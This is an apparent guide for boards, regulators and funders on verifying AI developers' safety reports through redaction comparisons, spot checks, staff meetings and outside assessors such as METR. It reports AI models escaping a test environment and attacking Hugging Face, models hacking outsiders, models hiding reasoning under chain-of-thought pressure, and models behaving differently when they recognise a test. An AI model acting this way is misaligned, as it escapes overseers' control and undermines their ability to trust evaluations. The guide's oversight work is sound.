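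Outside assessors already work this way. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts. When METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, it judged Anthropic's redactions against four criteria, starting with their scope. In a later version of that review, METR said it had read five passages that the public could not, few enough for a director to read before a meeting.

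Sometimes the missing material is a whole incident. Anthropic asked its model Mythos 5 whether the August section on misalignment misrepresented or left out anything the company knew, or redacted too much. The Next Web reports that the model produced its review in 24 minutes. The review called the section largely faithful but criticised Anthropic for completely redacting an incident that was among the most informative about how its models behave, and argued that the company could have published a more abstract account. Anthropic printed the criticism and called it fair, but did not add such an account. An overseer with access to the private version could read about the incident and decide whether it changes the overall impression the section gives.

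A review by the developer's own model costs almost nothing, so an overseer could request one on any section and write the questions. The overseer should get the full instructions and output. The review is not independent, as the Mythos 5 text itself acknowledged, because the developer trained the model and decides what it can read.

Some overseers will not get both versions. When a committee of the British Parliament asked Anthropic about the redactions in METR's wider study, the company refused to provide the missing material. Anthropic accepted in its reply of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". A regulator or funder in that position can at least ask for a count of the differences and a signed statement that none of them would change a reader's conclusion.

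Comparing versions also won't reveal a problem that the people who wrote the private report didn't know about, because both versions will be wrong in the same way. Anthropic had not considered its contractors' platforms as a source of risk when it wrote the February report, so the marked copy would not have shown that omission.

### Random spot checks

To find mistakes that appear in both versions, an overseer needs the records underneath. Nobody on a part-time board can check all of them, but a small random sample is feasible:

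1. Wait until the developer has signed the final report. If staff know earlier which claims will come up, they can tidy those and leave the rest.
2. Number every factual claim. A sentence with two figures in it counts as two claims.
3. Draw the numbers by lot in front of a witness.
4. For each claim, ask for the original record, such as a log, a set of survey answers or a dated decision. A summary that staff write for the occasion is no substitute.
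5. Note whether the record matches the claim, contradicts it or doesn't exist.

The developer must not use the record's sensitivity as a reason to swap one claim for another. If necessary, the overseer can read the record at the company's offices.

Suppose a report contains *N* claims, of which *K* are false, and the overseer checks *n*. Write C(*N*, *n*) for the number of ways to choose *n* claims out of *N*. Of these choices, C(*N* − *K*, *n*) avoid every false claim. The chance of catching at least one is therefore:

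1 − C(*N* − *K*, *n*) ÷ C(*N*, *n*)

If six of a disclosure's 60 claims are false and the overseer checks ten claims at random, the chance that all six false claims are among the 50 unchecked ones is 50/60 × 49/59 × 48/58 × 47/57 × 46/56 × 45/55, or about 32%. The overseer therefore has about a 68% chance of catching at least one. With 20 checks, this rises to 92%.

These figures assume that the record always exposes a false claim. That is true in some cases. For example, anyone who had asked Anthropic for the 16 final answers to its staff survey would have found only 15. But if a developer claims that its filters cover all traffic and produces a log of only the filtered platforms, a layperson may well accept the claim. The table therefore also shows the chances if a check exposes a false claim only half the time.

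| False claims among 60 | 10 perfect checks | 20 perfect checks | 10 checks that work half the time | 20 checks that work half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 33% | 8% | 17% |
| 3 | 43% | 71% | 23% | 42% |
| 6 | 68% | 92% | 41% | 67% |

Twenty mediocre checks are about as good as ten perfect ones. Paying someone to read the records with the overseer may therefore be worthwhile if it costs less than doubling the sample.

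Spot checks are good at finding widespread carelessness but poor at finding a single false claim. If an overseer correctly checks ten of a disclosure's 60 claims and finds nothing wrong, they can rule out, at 95% confidence, only that 15 or more of the 60 are false. A chair who tells the board "We checked ten claims and all were accurate" should add that up to 14 others could still be wrong.

The chance of catching a false claim grows over successive reports. If each report contains one false claim and the overseer checks ten claims in each without error, the chance of catching at least one false claim over four reports is 52%. The prospect of checks may also improve the reports, because staff who know that any sentence could be checked have a reason to find the supporting record before they write the sentence.

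### Claims that an overseer should always check

Drawing ten of 60 claims at random gives each a one in six chance of being checked, but some claims matter far more than others. A wrong date in an appendix does little harm, while an error in the sentence about the factor of two could mean that Anthropic has crossed a threshold.

The overseer should always check the claims that the conclusion depends on, and a random sample of the rest. To find the first group, the overseer can go through the numbered list and ask of each claim, "If this were false, would the rating or the decision change?" The developer should answer the same question separately, and the two should discuss any claim on which their answers differ.

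Suppose that five of the 60 claims are critical. The overseer checks all five and draws another five at random from the remaining 55. If the only false claim is critical, a perfect check is certain to catch it, compared with a 17% chance when all ten claims are drawn at random. If the only false claim is not critical, the chance falls from 17% to 9%. If six claims are false and none is critical, the chance of catching at least one falls from 68% to 45%. This is usually a good trade, but the overseer should still check some of the other claims at random, because the developer can predict which claims are critical and may take care only over those.

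Anthropic did something similar when it looked for misuse during the gap in its bioweapon filters. Staff read all 62 flagged conversations that had no obvious innocent explanation, but only a random 30 of the 378 that came from deliberate tests of the models' defences. The sample of 30 is weaker evidence, because if 35 of the 378 had been concerning, a random 30 would have missed them all about 5% of the time.

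### Cross-checks that need no expertise

Before asking for any records, an overseer can look for contradictions in what they already have.

Adding up the numbers is the quickest check. If a report lists 40 incidents and describes 31 as minor, six as serious and two as still under investigation, one is missing. The gap may be a typing error or an incident that nobody wanted to classify. Every percentage should also come with the total it was calculated from, and that total should be the same wherever the developer mentions that test.

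Dates are nearly as easy to check, provided the overseer finds out when a problem began as well as when the developer responded. In April 2026, after a tip from outside the company, Anthropic found that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain a key to its systems and had used models outside their assigned work. The Next Web reports that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. The contractors' route had been open for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Both facts are in the August report. A developer that wanted to look good could truthfully mention only the 90 minutes, so the overseer should always ask when the problem began and how it was discovered.

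Comparing what a developer tells different audiences takes longer, because somebody has to collect the statements. The table compares statements about the speed-up at Anthropic. The figure from the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 comes from Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and the wording from early November comes from Cotra.

| Date in 2026 | Audience | Anthropic's statement |
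|---|---|---|
| August | The public | Significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| August | Readers of the private report | Just below two, but plausibly above it |
| Late September | Readers of the system card for Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times as fast |
| Early November | Investors | It "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 10 November | Investors | It had met the threshold, based partly on expected progress |
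| 4 December | British MPs | It broadly agreed with METR, which had found about twice the earlier rate |

No two of these statements directly contradict each other, and they may not all measure the same thing. "At least 1.5" is true of a speed-up of either 1.6 or 1.97. But a director who saw the statements together could ask for the company's best estimate on each date, with its range. If the estimate barely changed between August and November, the statements differ mostly in wording.

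Companies often describe risks most pessimistically in their filings to investors. They list risks there partly because they may face legal claims if they leave something out, so cautious wording can be routine legal practice. Even so, the overseer should expect the safety report to include any risk serious enough to mention to investors.

In another example, Anthropic wrote to Congress that incidents in which its models had hacked outsiders were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as evidence of misaligned goals. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a complaint about this letter from Nathan Calvin, an AI safety campaigner, who says Anthropic later walked it back. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, agreed that the company could have handled it better. In August, Anthropic raised its misalignment rating because of what appear to be the same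 incidents. The two positions are compatible, because a company can think misconfiguration is the best explanation and still raise a rating in case it is wrong. But members of Congress who read only the letter would have missed the company's doubts.

The most productive comparison is probably between incidents and safeguards. The overseer lists the safeguards that a report relies on, then checks which of them should have prevented each incident in the log. If that safeguard failed, the failure should appear in the report next to the claim that the safeguard works. The review by Mythos 5 contained a finding of this kind. One safeguard in the misalignment argument, a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training, had failed repeatedly. Some test material had leaked into the training data, either because of these failures or by other routes. The review also described one part of the argument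 as "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic thought both points were worth addressing in more detail, given more time, but published the report without doing so.

A layperson could have found the failed mechanism by comparing the two lists, but only if someone had kept an honest incident log. The log should therefore come from the people who record the incidents rather than those who write the report.

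### Hearing from staff

An overseer can't learn from records about an incident that nobody wrote down or a test that staff persuaded themselves not to run, so the overseer has to hear from the people who do the work. One model is the New York Stock Exchange's requirement that company audit committees meet internal auditors separately from management.

The directors of an AI developer could similarly hold a private meeting with a few safety staff after each report. The overseer should choose whom to invite, and hold the meeting every time so that attending it doesn't mark anyone as a complainer. No manager should be present or receive notes with names in them. It helps to ask everybody the same few questions:

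- Which sentence in the report would you have written differently?
- Did you or a colleague object to anything, and what happened?
- Which result surprised you most, and is it in the report?
- What should I ask for that I haven't?

These questions need no technical knowledge, and the answers usually lead to a document, which the overseer should get before acting. OpenAI's directors relied on Mira Murati's screenshots without speaking to several of the people in them, and this weakened their case. A single unhappy employee may be mistaken or have a grudge, so the overseer should treat the employee's account as a reason to check the record.

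Anthropic's rule that at least 200 employees receive the unredacted risk report makes such meetings more useful, because each recipient can compare it with the public version and notice a misleading cut. But who receives the report matters more than how many people do. Perhaps only five of the 200 know the evidence behind a given claim. If each of the five independently had a 20% chance of speaking up about a false claim, there would be a 67% chance that at least one did. If all five work for the manager who wrote the claim, their decisions are hardly independent, and the chance could be much lower.

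An overseer should ask which teams the 200 recipients belong to, when they received the report and how they can object, and should confirm each time that Anthropic followed the rule. Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that "nothing in RSP v3 is a commitment", because the company can change its policy when it likes. That is too sweeping for a rule this specific, which Anthropic would have to break or openly rewrite. But the company's ability to change its policy is a good reason to enter the rule in the commitments register.

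Staff who want to report something serious also need protection. SB 53, California's 2025 law on large AI developers, protects employees who assess catastrophic risks if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel and share the reports with their directors at least once a quarter. A director can therefore ask for the latest reports. If there are none, either staff have no concerns or they don't trust the channel. An anonymous survey asking staff whether they know about the channel and would use it could help tell which.

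The law mostly covers current staff in particular jobs, so overseers should also read the company's standard exit agreement. Until 2024, under OpenAI's agreements, departing employees could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. A lawyer on a board could have spotted that clause in ten minutes. Funders and regulators, who have no right to attend staff meetings, can ask for a copy of the agreement and publish their own contact address.

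### Error, selective emphasis and deceit

When a claim turns out to be misleading, an overseer will want to know whether someone intended it to mislead. The author may have believed the claim and been wrong (error), known the whole picture but presented only the reassuring part (selective emphasis), or known that readers would come away with a false belief and wanted them to (deceit).

Most checks can reveal what a company knew, but few can reveal what anyone wanted.

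| Check | What it can show about intent | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the two versions | The company knew about the less reassuring wording | Whether it cut the wording to protect secrets or to reassure readers |
| Random spot checks | Most of the mistakes favour the developer | Whether anybody planned that |
| Dates and incident records | Someone knew about a problem before publication | Whether the person who signed the report knew |
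| Statements to different audiences | The company described the same facts differently | Whether different teams wrote without consulting each other |
| Private meetings with staff | Someone warned the author, who then kept the wording | Whether the witness is right, until a document confirms it |

The direction of the mistakes is useful evidence. If each mistake were equally likely to favor or hurt the developer, six out of six would favor it only about 2% of the time. Even that wouldn't prove deceit, because people check bad news more carefully than good news. An author who double-checks only the alarming figures will produce a biased report without lying. In either case, the remedy is to have someone outside the team check the comforting figures.

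A direct written question is a better test of whether a developer intends to mislead. For GPT-5, METR sent OpenAI what it called an assurance checklist, and METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the answers made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. An overseer could ask, "Do you know of anything, in the report or outside it, that would make a reasonable reader doubt this conclusion?" Selective emphasis is much harder in reply to that question than in a 186-page report, because the person answering has to either disclose the missing evidence or sign a false statement, which may carry legal penalties.

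The developer's response to a correction also helps distinguish error from misrepresentation. If the developer repeats a claim after learning that its own records contradict it, error is no longer a plausible explanation. Anthropic itself disclosed the gap in its bioweapon filters and then corrected its February rating, which suggests that the original claim was an error. Mowshowitz thought the August report reflected well on the company overall, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". That presumption is reasonable after so much unflattering disclosure, but an overseer with access to the records can check it.

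Selective emphasis better describes the sentence about the factor of two, perhaps with confidentiality as the motive. The sentence was not an error in this sense, because Anthropic had written down its doubts in the private version. Deceit seems unlikely, because Anthropic gave METR the private report and allowed it to publish the criticism, although Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's review.

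Overseers can insist on a correction without deciding why a claim was wrong. Intent matters more when they decide how to treat the developer's other claims. If the claim was an honest mistake, they should check other claims that came from the same team or the same kind of record. If it relied on selective emphasis, they should require the omitted evidence to appear next to the claim in this report and the next one. If they find deceit, they can no longer rely on anything that only the developer vouches for, including the records it chose to hand over, and they will need a lawyer and an outside assessor before the next meeting.

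## Hiring an outside assessor and reading the result

Overseers need an outside assessor even when nobody has lied to them, because an honest report can still rest on weak evidence.

The overseer should mostly ask the assessor whether the developer's evidence is sufficient. A director can read that a model failed a test of hacking ability, but it takes a specialist to tell whether the testers gave the model good enough tools to show what it could do. Specialists are also more likely to notice a route to harm that the developer never considered, or a threshold set at the wrong level. The overseer should still make the final decision, because an assessor can estimate that a monitoring system misses one attack in ten but has no special authority on whether the company should accept that.

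A good assessor also knows which answers to doubt. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot sabotage report in 2025, it asked the company to confirm a list of assumptions. One was that training had not put pressure on the model's chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. A model penalised in training for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out. Anthropic first indicated that the pressure was negligible. METR asked for details, which few lay directors would have known to do. Anthropic then looked again, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

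### Asking for an answer that a board can use

It is better for an overseer to ask the assessor about one claim at a time, quoting the developer's exact words and explaining which decision depends on them. A general question such as "Is this report sound?" may get forty pages of qualifications.

METR's review of the pilot report is an example of a usable answer. METR listed 16 claims and assessed whether Anthropic had presented the evidence for each one clearly and completely, whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR agreed with it. It graded the evidence and the reasoning as "sufficient", "non-critical" or "critical". "Non-critical" meant at least one significant problem that did not invalidate the report's main conclusion, and "critical" meant a problem serious enough for METR to reject that conclusion.

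METR agreed with 14 of the claims and mostly agreed with the other two. It found significant problems with five and gave no "critical" grades. A director can read these results in a minute and then read about the two claims that METR only mostly accepted. Those claims were that Claude Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks and that it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. Grading the argument separately from the conclusion matters because an assessor can agree with a conclusion and still find the case for it inadequate, as METR did with Anthropic's February claim about automated research.

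For the invented model Larch 3, a board could send its assessor this request:

> The company claims, "Our monitoring catches at least 95% of Larch 3's attempts to hide a security flaw in our code." On 11 December we have to decide whether Larch 3 may keep editing security code.
>
> 1. Do you agree with the claim? Please answer yes, mostly, mostly not, no, or can't tell.
> 2. Whatever your own view, does the company's evidence support the claim?
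> 3. What problems did you find? Mark each one minor, significant (it makes the claim less certain) or critical (it could change our decision).
> 4. What did you ask for and not receive?
> 5. What would change your answer?

Without "can't tell", an assessor who had too little access might choose "mostly" and sound more reassuring than they intended.

The board should also ask for the assessor's first list of problems, because it is better evidence than the published list of how careful a company is before anyone checks its work. An earlier draft of METR's pilot review listed 17 minor issues and six significant ones, and the published version lists nine minor and three significant. Anthropic had dealt with many of the points in the meantime, which improved its report.

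### The terms METR worked under

How much overseers can rely on an assessor's opinion depends partly on the terms of the work. METR has published its terms for several projects, and they vary widely.

| METR's work | What METR saw | What the developer controlled | What METR told readers about that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, August 2025 | The model, and sensitive information about it | OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text | That OpenAI's approval was required |
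| Review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report, October 2025 | The unredacted report, an internal review of it, sample test data and answers to follow-up questions | Anthropic checked the text before publication and changed nothing | That the check took place, and whether the redactions in Anthropic's own report were justified |
| Pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, February to March 2026 | Each company's most capable internal models, and private information about their use and monitoring | Companies could redact their own information or withdraw silently, but could not veto the report | The redactions that METR considered highly relevant |
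| Assessment of AI acceleration at Anthropic, August to October 2026 | Internal data and staff, but not the unreleased models themselves | Anthropic could decline requests and redact any non-public information | That Anthropic had redacted material, and whether the findings depended on it |

OpenAI could have blocked METR's entire GPT-5 report, and METR said so in a note at the top. In the 2026 projects, companies could remove confidential facts but could not veto METR's conclusions. They still had considerable power. For example, a fifth company could have joined the spring pilot and then withdrawn without readers knowing.

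None of these companies paid for the work. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no compensation for such work, though developers give it free use of their models. Donations fund METR, and its funding policy prohibits donations from employees of leading AI companies.

But METR depends on developers for access. In its report on the spring pilot, METR explained that its need for good working relationships had affected its decisions. It set a "relatively high bar" for contesting redactions and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, though it stood by its conclusions. An assessor hired by a board would face less of this pressure if the board ordered management to cooperate, because access would no longer depend on the goodwill of the people under review.

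A report can also withhold evidence without visible redactions. The February section on automated research had no redactions for METR to comment on, but METR noted that the section relied substantially on private tests, monitoring and the staff survey. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out. An overseer should therefore ask the assessor about all the evidence the public can't see, including anything that never appeared in a draft.

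### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Even when an assessor has good access, readers may be able to check little of the result. METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic is an example. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held around 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Brinsa reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations, and that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

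Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A speedup of around 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Part of the evidence is public. On an index that combines many benchmarks, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions, and its estimate was 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Someone who saw only the public figures could reasonably argue that the acceleration was small.

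METR had seen more than these figures, but it disclosed in its redaction statement that Anthropic had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could help other developers speed up. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. An overseer can learn from the statement and table that the redactions mattered, who made them and why, and roughly what evidence to ask for.

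A redaction statement can't show that METR interpreted the hidden evidence correctly. METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about it. Another competent team might have read the same files and settled on 1.5. Brinsa quotes METR as saying that readers have to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal".

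A reader also can't tell whether the redactions were necessary. METR recorded Anthropic's reason but did not endorse it. For the 2025 pilot, Anthropic had asked for public comment on its redactions, and METR answered four questions about them:

- What kind of material did the company remove, and how much?
- Are its stated reasons good ones?
- Do the redactions strike a fair balance between the company's interests and the public's?
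- Do they affect any point on which the assessor disagrees with the company?

METR found those redactions reasonable, confirmed that Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred, and persuaded the company to summarise some of the missing material. Overseers should put the same four questions to any assessor who has seen both versions. They could also ask whether the assessor's estimate would be higher, lower or the same without the redacted evidence, since the answer would give away few secrets. If METR had answered "lower", readers would have known that the redacted material pointed to a faster speed-up.

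### Assessors with a desk in the building

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company to confirm that it was slowing down. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Amodei promised evaluators at Anthropic about the same access as the company's own risk teams, and the right to publish their findings. Anthropic could redact material that was proprietary, legally privileged or sensitive for security, but not a finding simply because it was unfavourable.

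Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving employees of METR, an outside evaluator, access to its internal AI tools. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six received company equipment and workspace. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic argued that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, and that evaluators with deep access could instead share evidence and conclusions with the public.

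Krywko's article quotes two critics of embedded auditing. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, predicts embedded auditors will go to staff drinks, make friends and find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Neither trusts the limits on redaction. Chiodo thinks a company has "already lost the game in terms of safety" if it reserves the right to redact in its first proposal, and Edwards expects commercial and political considerations to determine what gets cut.

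Chiodo also says that auditors can do nothing with a million documents and mainly need access to people. That makes his worry about capture harder to resolve, because auditors who talk to staff every day will get to know them. Rotating the auditors would help. US bank regulators station examiners inside the largest banks and rotate them every few years, partly for this reason. A developer's overseers could also ask that the final conclusions be written by someone who has never worked in the developer's offices.

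There is a little evidence against capture so far. After eleven weeks at Anthropic, METR wrote publicly that the models covered by the company's August report had plausibly already crossed its early-warning threshold. But friendships would affect an evaluator more in their third year than in their first eleven weeks. The objection to redaction looks stronger for now. Anthropic let METR publish an unflattering conclusion, as Amodei promised, but removed most of the best evidence, so outsiders could not check the conclusion.

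There may also be too few qualified people. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs someone to match every role in the development team, because nobody can audit a role they don't understand. METR's website lists 25 technical staff, so if it assigned six to each developer, it could cover four companies and have one person left for all its other work. Access alone doesn't solve this shortage, and Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter.

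### Who checks the auditors?

Six large developers have agreed under a White House accord to hire outside auditors, so many more companies will soon be selling this kind of work. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not specify who is qualified, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality.

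Avani Desai discloses in her article that she runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so she would probably gain from rules that favour accredited assessors. But a layperson can check her main point by looking for the definitions in the accord. Her other advice is also sensible, regardless of who profits from it. An overseer should find out whether the assessor helped to design the safeguards under review, who decided what the assessment would cover, and what other business the two companies do together. For instance, Anthropic has named the consulting firm Accenture as one of its evaluators, so a trustee could ask for a list of everything else that either company sells to the other.

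In *Audit Cards* (2025), Staufer, Reuel and colleagues propose a standard set of facts that an assessor's report should contain about itself. They drew on 25 earlier papers, then scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outsiders. They gave each item 0 for no information, 1 for a minimal account and 2 for a full one. The table applies their six items to METR's November assessment.

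| Item | What the reader should learn | Average score out of 2 | METR's November assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | The assessors' expertise and background | 0.75 | METR staff, equal to about 2.5 people full time |
| What | The scope, the aim, and what would make the result out of date | 1.25 | The pace of improvement at Anthropic as of October 2026 |
| How | The methods, and why they fit the question | 1.15 | Benchmark trends, internal data and about 15 interviews |
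| Access | What the assessors could use, with how much time and money | 0.35 | Eleven weeks with records and staff, without the unreleased models |
| Integrity | Who chose the assessors and who paid them | 0.15 | No payment, but free use of models |
| Review | Who checked the work, and how to report an error | 1.10 | Ask whether anyone outside METR checked the methods |

For each item, the assessors should also justify their choices, state their assumptions and admit the limits of their work. The 20 reports scored higher on limits (1.30) than on assumptions (0.56).

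The lowest scores were for access and integrity, which are among the easiest items for a layperson to understand. These scores measure only how fully a report covers an item. A report that discloses that the assessor is related to the chief executive would score well on integrity, but the overseer would still need a different assessor.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

Auditors and accountants offer two main levels of assurance, which their customers often confuse. The international standard ISAE 3000 defines both.

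With *reasonable assurance*, the assessor gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, then states the conclusion directly: "In our opinion, the company ran all five planned tests." An annual financial audit gives this same level of assurance, which is high but not absolute.

With *limited assurance*, the assessor does less work, often mainly interviews and comparisons of figures, and accepts a higher risk of being wrong. The conclusion takes a negative form: "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the company did not run all five planned tests." A hurried director could easily read this as confirmation that the company ran all five. The conclusion's value depends on how thoroughly the assessor looked, so the overseer should ask for the hours spent and the procedures used.

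Either kind of assurance requires suitable criteria, meaning a clear standard to check the facts against. An accountant could give reasonable assurance that a developer ran its planned tests or sent the unredacted report to 200 employees. They would struggle to give it for the claim that "the risk is very low", because there are no agreed rules for what that means. Krywko notes that no standard yet exists for a rigorous AI audit. An assurance report with a confident opinion may therefore cover only the procedures around a safety claim, and the overseer would still need specialists such as METR to assess the claim itself.

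A cheaper option is an agreed-upon procedures engagement, in which the overseer specifies the checks and the accountant reports the results of each, without giving an overall opinion. This suits random spot checks of a developer's records.

Assessors can vouch only for what they examined. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute could not properly run tests "to verify the effectiveness of the final configuration". In such a case, a company could truthfully write that a government institute had tested its model.

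### When the model recognises the test

Even a well-paid assessor with full access can't yet rule out that a model behaves differently in response to signs that it is being tested. In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, reported an experiment in which researchers gave models the same tasks but varied who appeared to be asking. Krywko reports that the effects were small on average. But when the user seemed to work for an AI lab, the models tended to give more cautious answers, and their reasoning was longer and more critical. If these results hold, an assessor who is recognisable as one may see more careful behaviour than customers do.

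Older models sometimes wrote in their chain of thought that they had recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said newer ones no longer do so visibly. "We don't really know how to solve it as a field," he said.

METR's main disagreement with Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 was over this problem. METR thought the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results of the alignment tests, which look for signs that a model is pursuing goals of its own. It also knew of some minor misbehaviour that those tests had missed. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but wrote that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Assessors don't have that evidence for a new model, or for one that only the company's staff use.

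Chiodo proposes sampling what a model does when it doesn't expect anyone to be looking. Steinhardt objects that this cannot reveal new problems before they happen. Both are probably right, so an overseer could ask for samples of real use as well as tests. The overseer should also ask the assessor how the conclusion would change if the model had recognised every test. The answer may be that the model could have done better on a test of ability, or that a test of behaviour shows little about what the model does when nobody is watching. A lay reader can record either answer next to the claim, and should be wary of an assessor who says that recognising the tests would make no difference.

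### Sharing an assessor

Small bodies can split the cost of an outside assessor. If a specialist charges $30,000 to examine the five most important claims in a risk report, six foundations could pay $5,000 each. The Alan Turing Institute's idea of a shared hub for British regulators would work similarly. The members should agree in advance who chooses the claims, because otherwise the choice will probably reflect the largest funder's interests.

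Confidentiality limits what overseers who share an assessor can tell each other. A developer that shows its board private test results won't want the board's assessor discussing them with five foundations, so sharing works best for public documents. If the assessor makes a mistake, all the members will rely on it. A second specialist could re-examine one claim each year, without seeing the first answer, for perhaps a sixth of the original fee.

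### Using a language model to read the report

A language model can do much of the clerical work for a few dollars. It can list every factual claim in a 186-page report with its page number, set the report's wording beside the previous report's, and pick out promises for the commitments register. A layperson can check the output, because these tasks mostly involve whether a statement appears in the text and whether passages agree. Language models sometimes invent or subtly alter text, so the overseer should require an exact quotation for every item and search for it in the original document.

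The model's omissions are harder to notice. To estimate how many there are, the overseer can list the claims on ten random pages by hand and compare that list with the model's. If the overseer finds 40 claims and the model's list includes 34 of them, the model is missing about 15%. That would be good enough for drawing a random sample of claims but not for concluding that the developer never mentioned a risk. The overseer can also plant a few errors in an old report and see how many the model finds.

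Using a model made by the company under review creates a conflict of interest. Anthropic's own model did criticise the company's August report, so such a model won't necessarily give a favourable review, but the overseer can't tell whether it is more lenient with its maker than with other companies. Depending on the contract, the company may also be able to read the overseer's questions and learn which claims they doubt. A competitor's model might be too harsh, and using it could mean sending a confidential report to a rival. For private documents, the safest choice is a downloadable model that runs on the overseer's own computer.

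An overseer can test whether an AI model favours the developer whose report it is assessing. The overseer makes a copy of the report with invented names for the developer and its models, runs the same request on both versions several times, and counts the criticisms. If the model raises about 12 problems under the invented names and 7 under the real ones, the overseer should stop using it for this company. Similar counts are only mildly reassuring, because the model may recognise the report without the real names.

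Transluce's results suggest also checking whether the model's answer depends on who seems to be asking. If models reason more critically for people who seem to work at AI labs, a trustee who introduces herself as a lawyer might get a less critical reading than a researcher would. This is a guess, because the experiment did not cover reading safety reports, but the trustee can easily run the request once with each description and compare the answers. She should give the model's findings to the human assessor as a list of questions. A model can argue fluently that a test was too easy, and a layperson is no better able to judge that argument than the developer's original claim.

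## What a board, a small regulator and a funder can each demand, and when to run the checks

Developers owe different things to different overseers, so even an overseer with excellent questions may get no answers. As of December 2026, a committee of OpenAI's nonprofit can stop the release of a model, a state agency can receive reports that the public may not see, and a foundation can demand little beyond what it wrote into its grant agreement.

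### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls the company by appointing its directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change with conditions. Most of the safety conditions are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI.

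Under this agreement, the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even if the model is within OpenAI's own thresholds. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, does not sit on the company's board but may attend all its meetings and is entitled to the information its directors receive. In safety decisions, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

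The committee has used its power. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns on OpenAI's restructuring, quotes Kolter's testimony in *Musk v. Altman* that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that the committee's requests for more data had also delayed other models, and that nobody had resisted. A lay member can easily request more data, because withholding approval until a missing result arrives takes no expertise.

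But the committee has to hear about a problem in time. Altman or someone he designates makes the ordinary decision to release a model, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). It is also unclear how much OpenAI tells the committee about incidents. In July 2026 the company disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The agents had been communicating on an improvised message board since 12 May. On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and three days later OpenAI resumed the tests. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee knew about any of this. A weekly incident log would have given the committee at least two chances to ask for a pause.

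The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that they have their own staff. They could probably get some, because OpenAI must give the Foundation the people and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. But most of that board's members also sit on the company's board, so they may be reluctant to insist.

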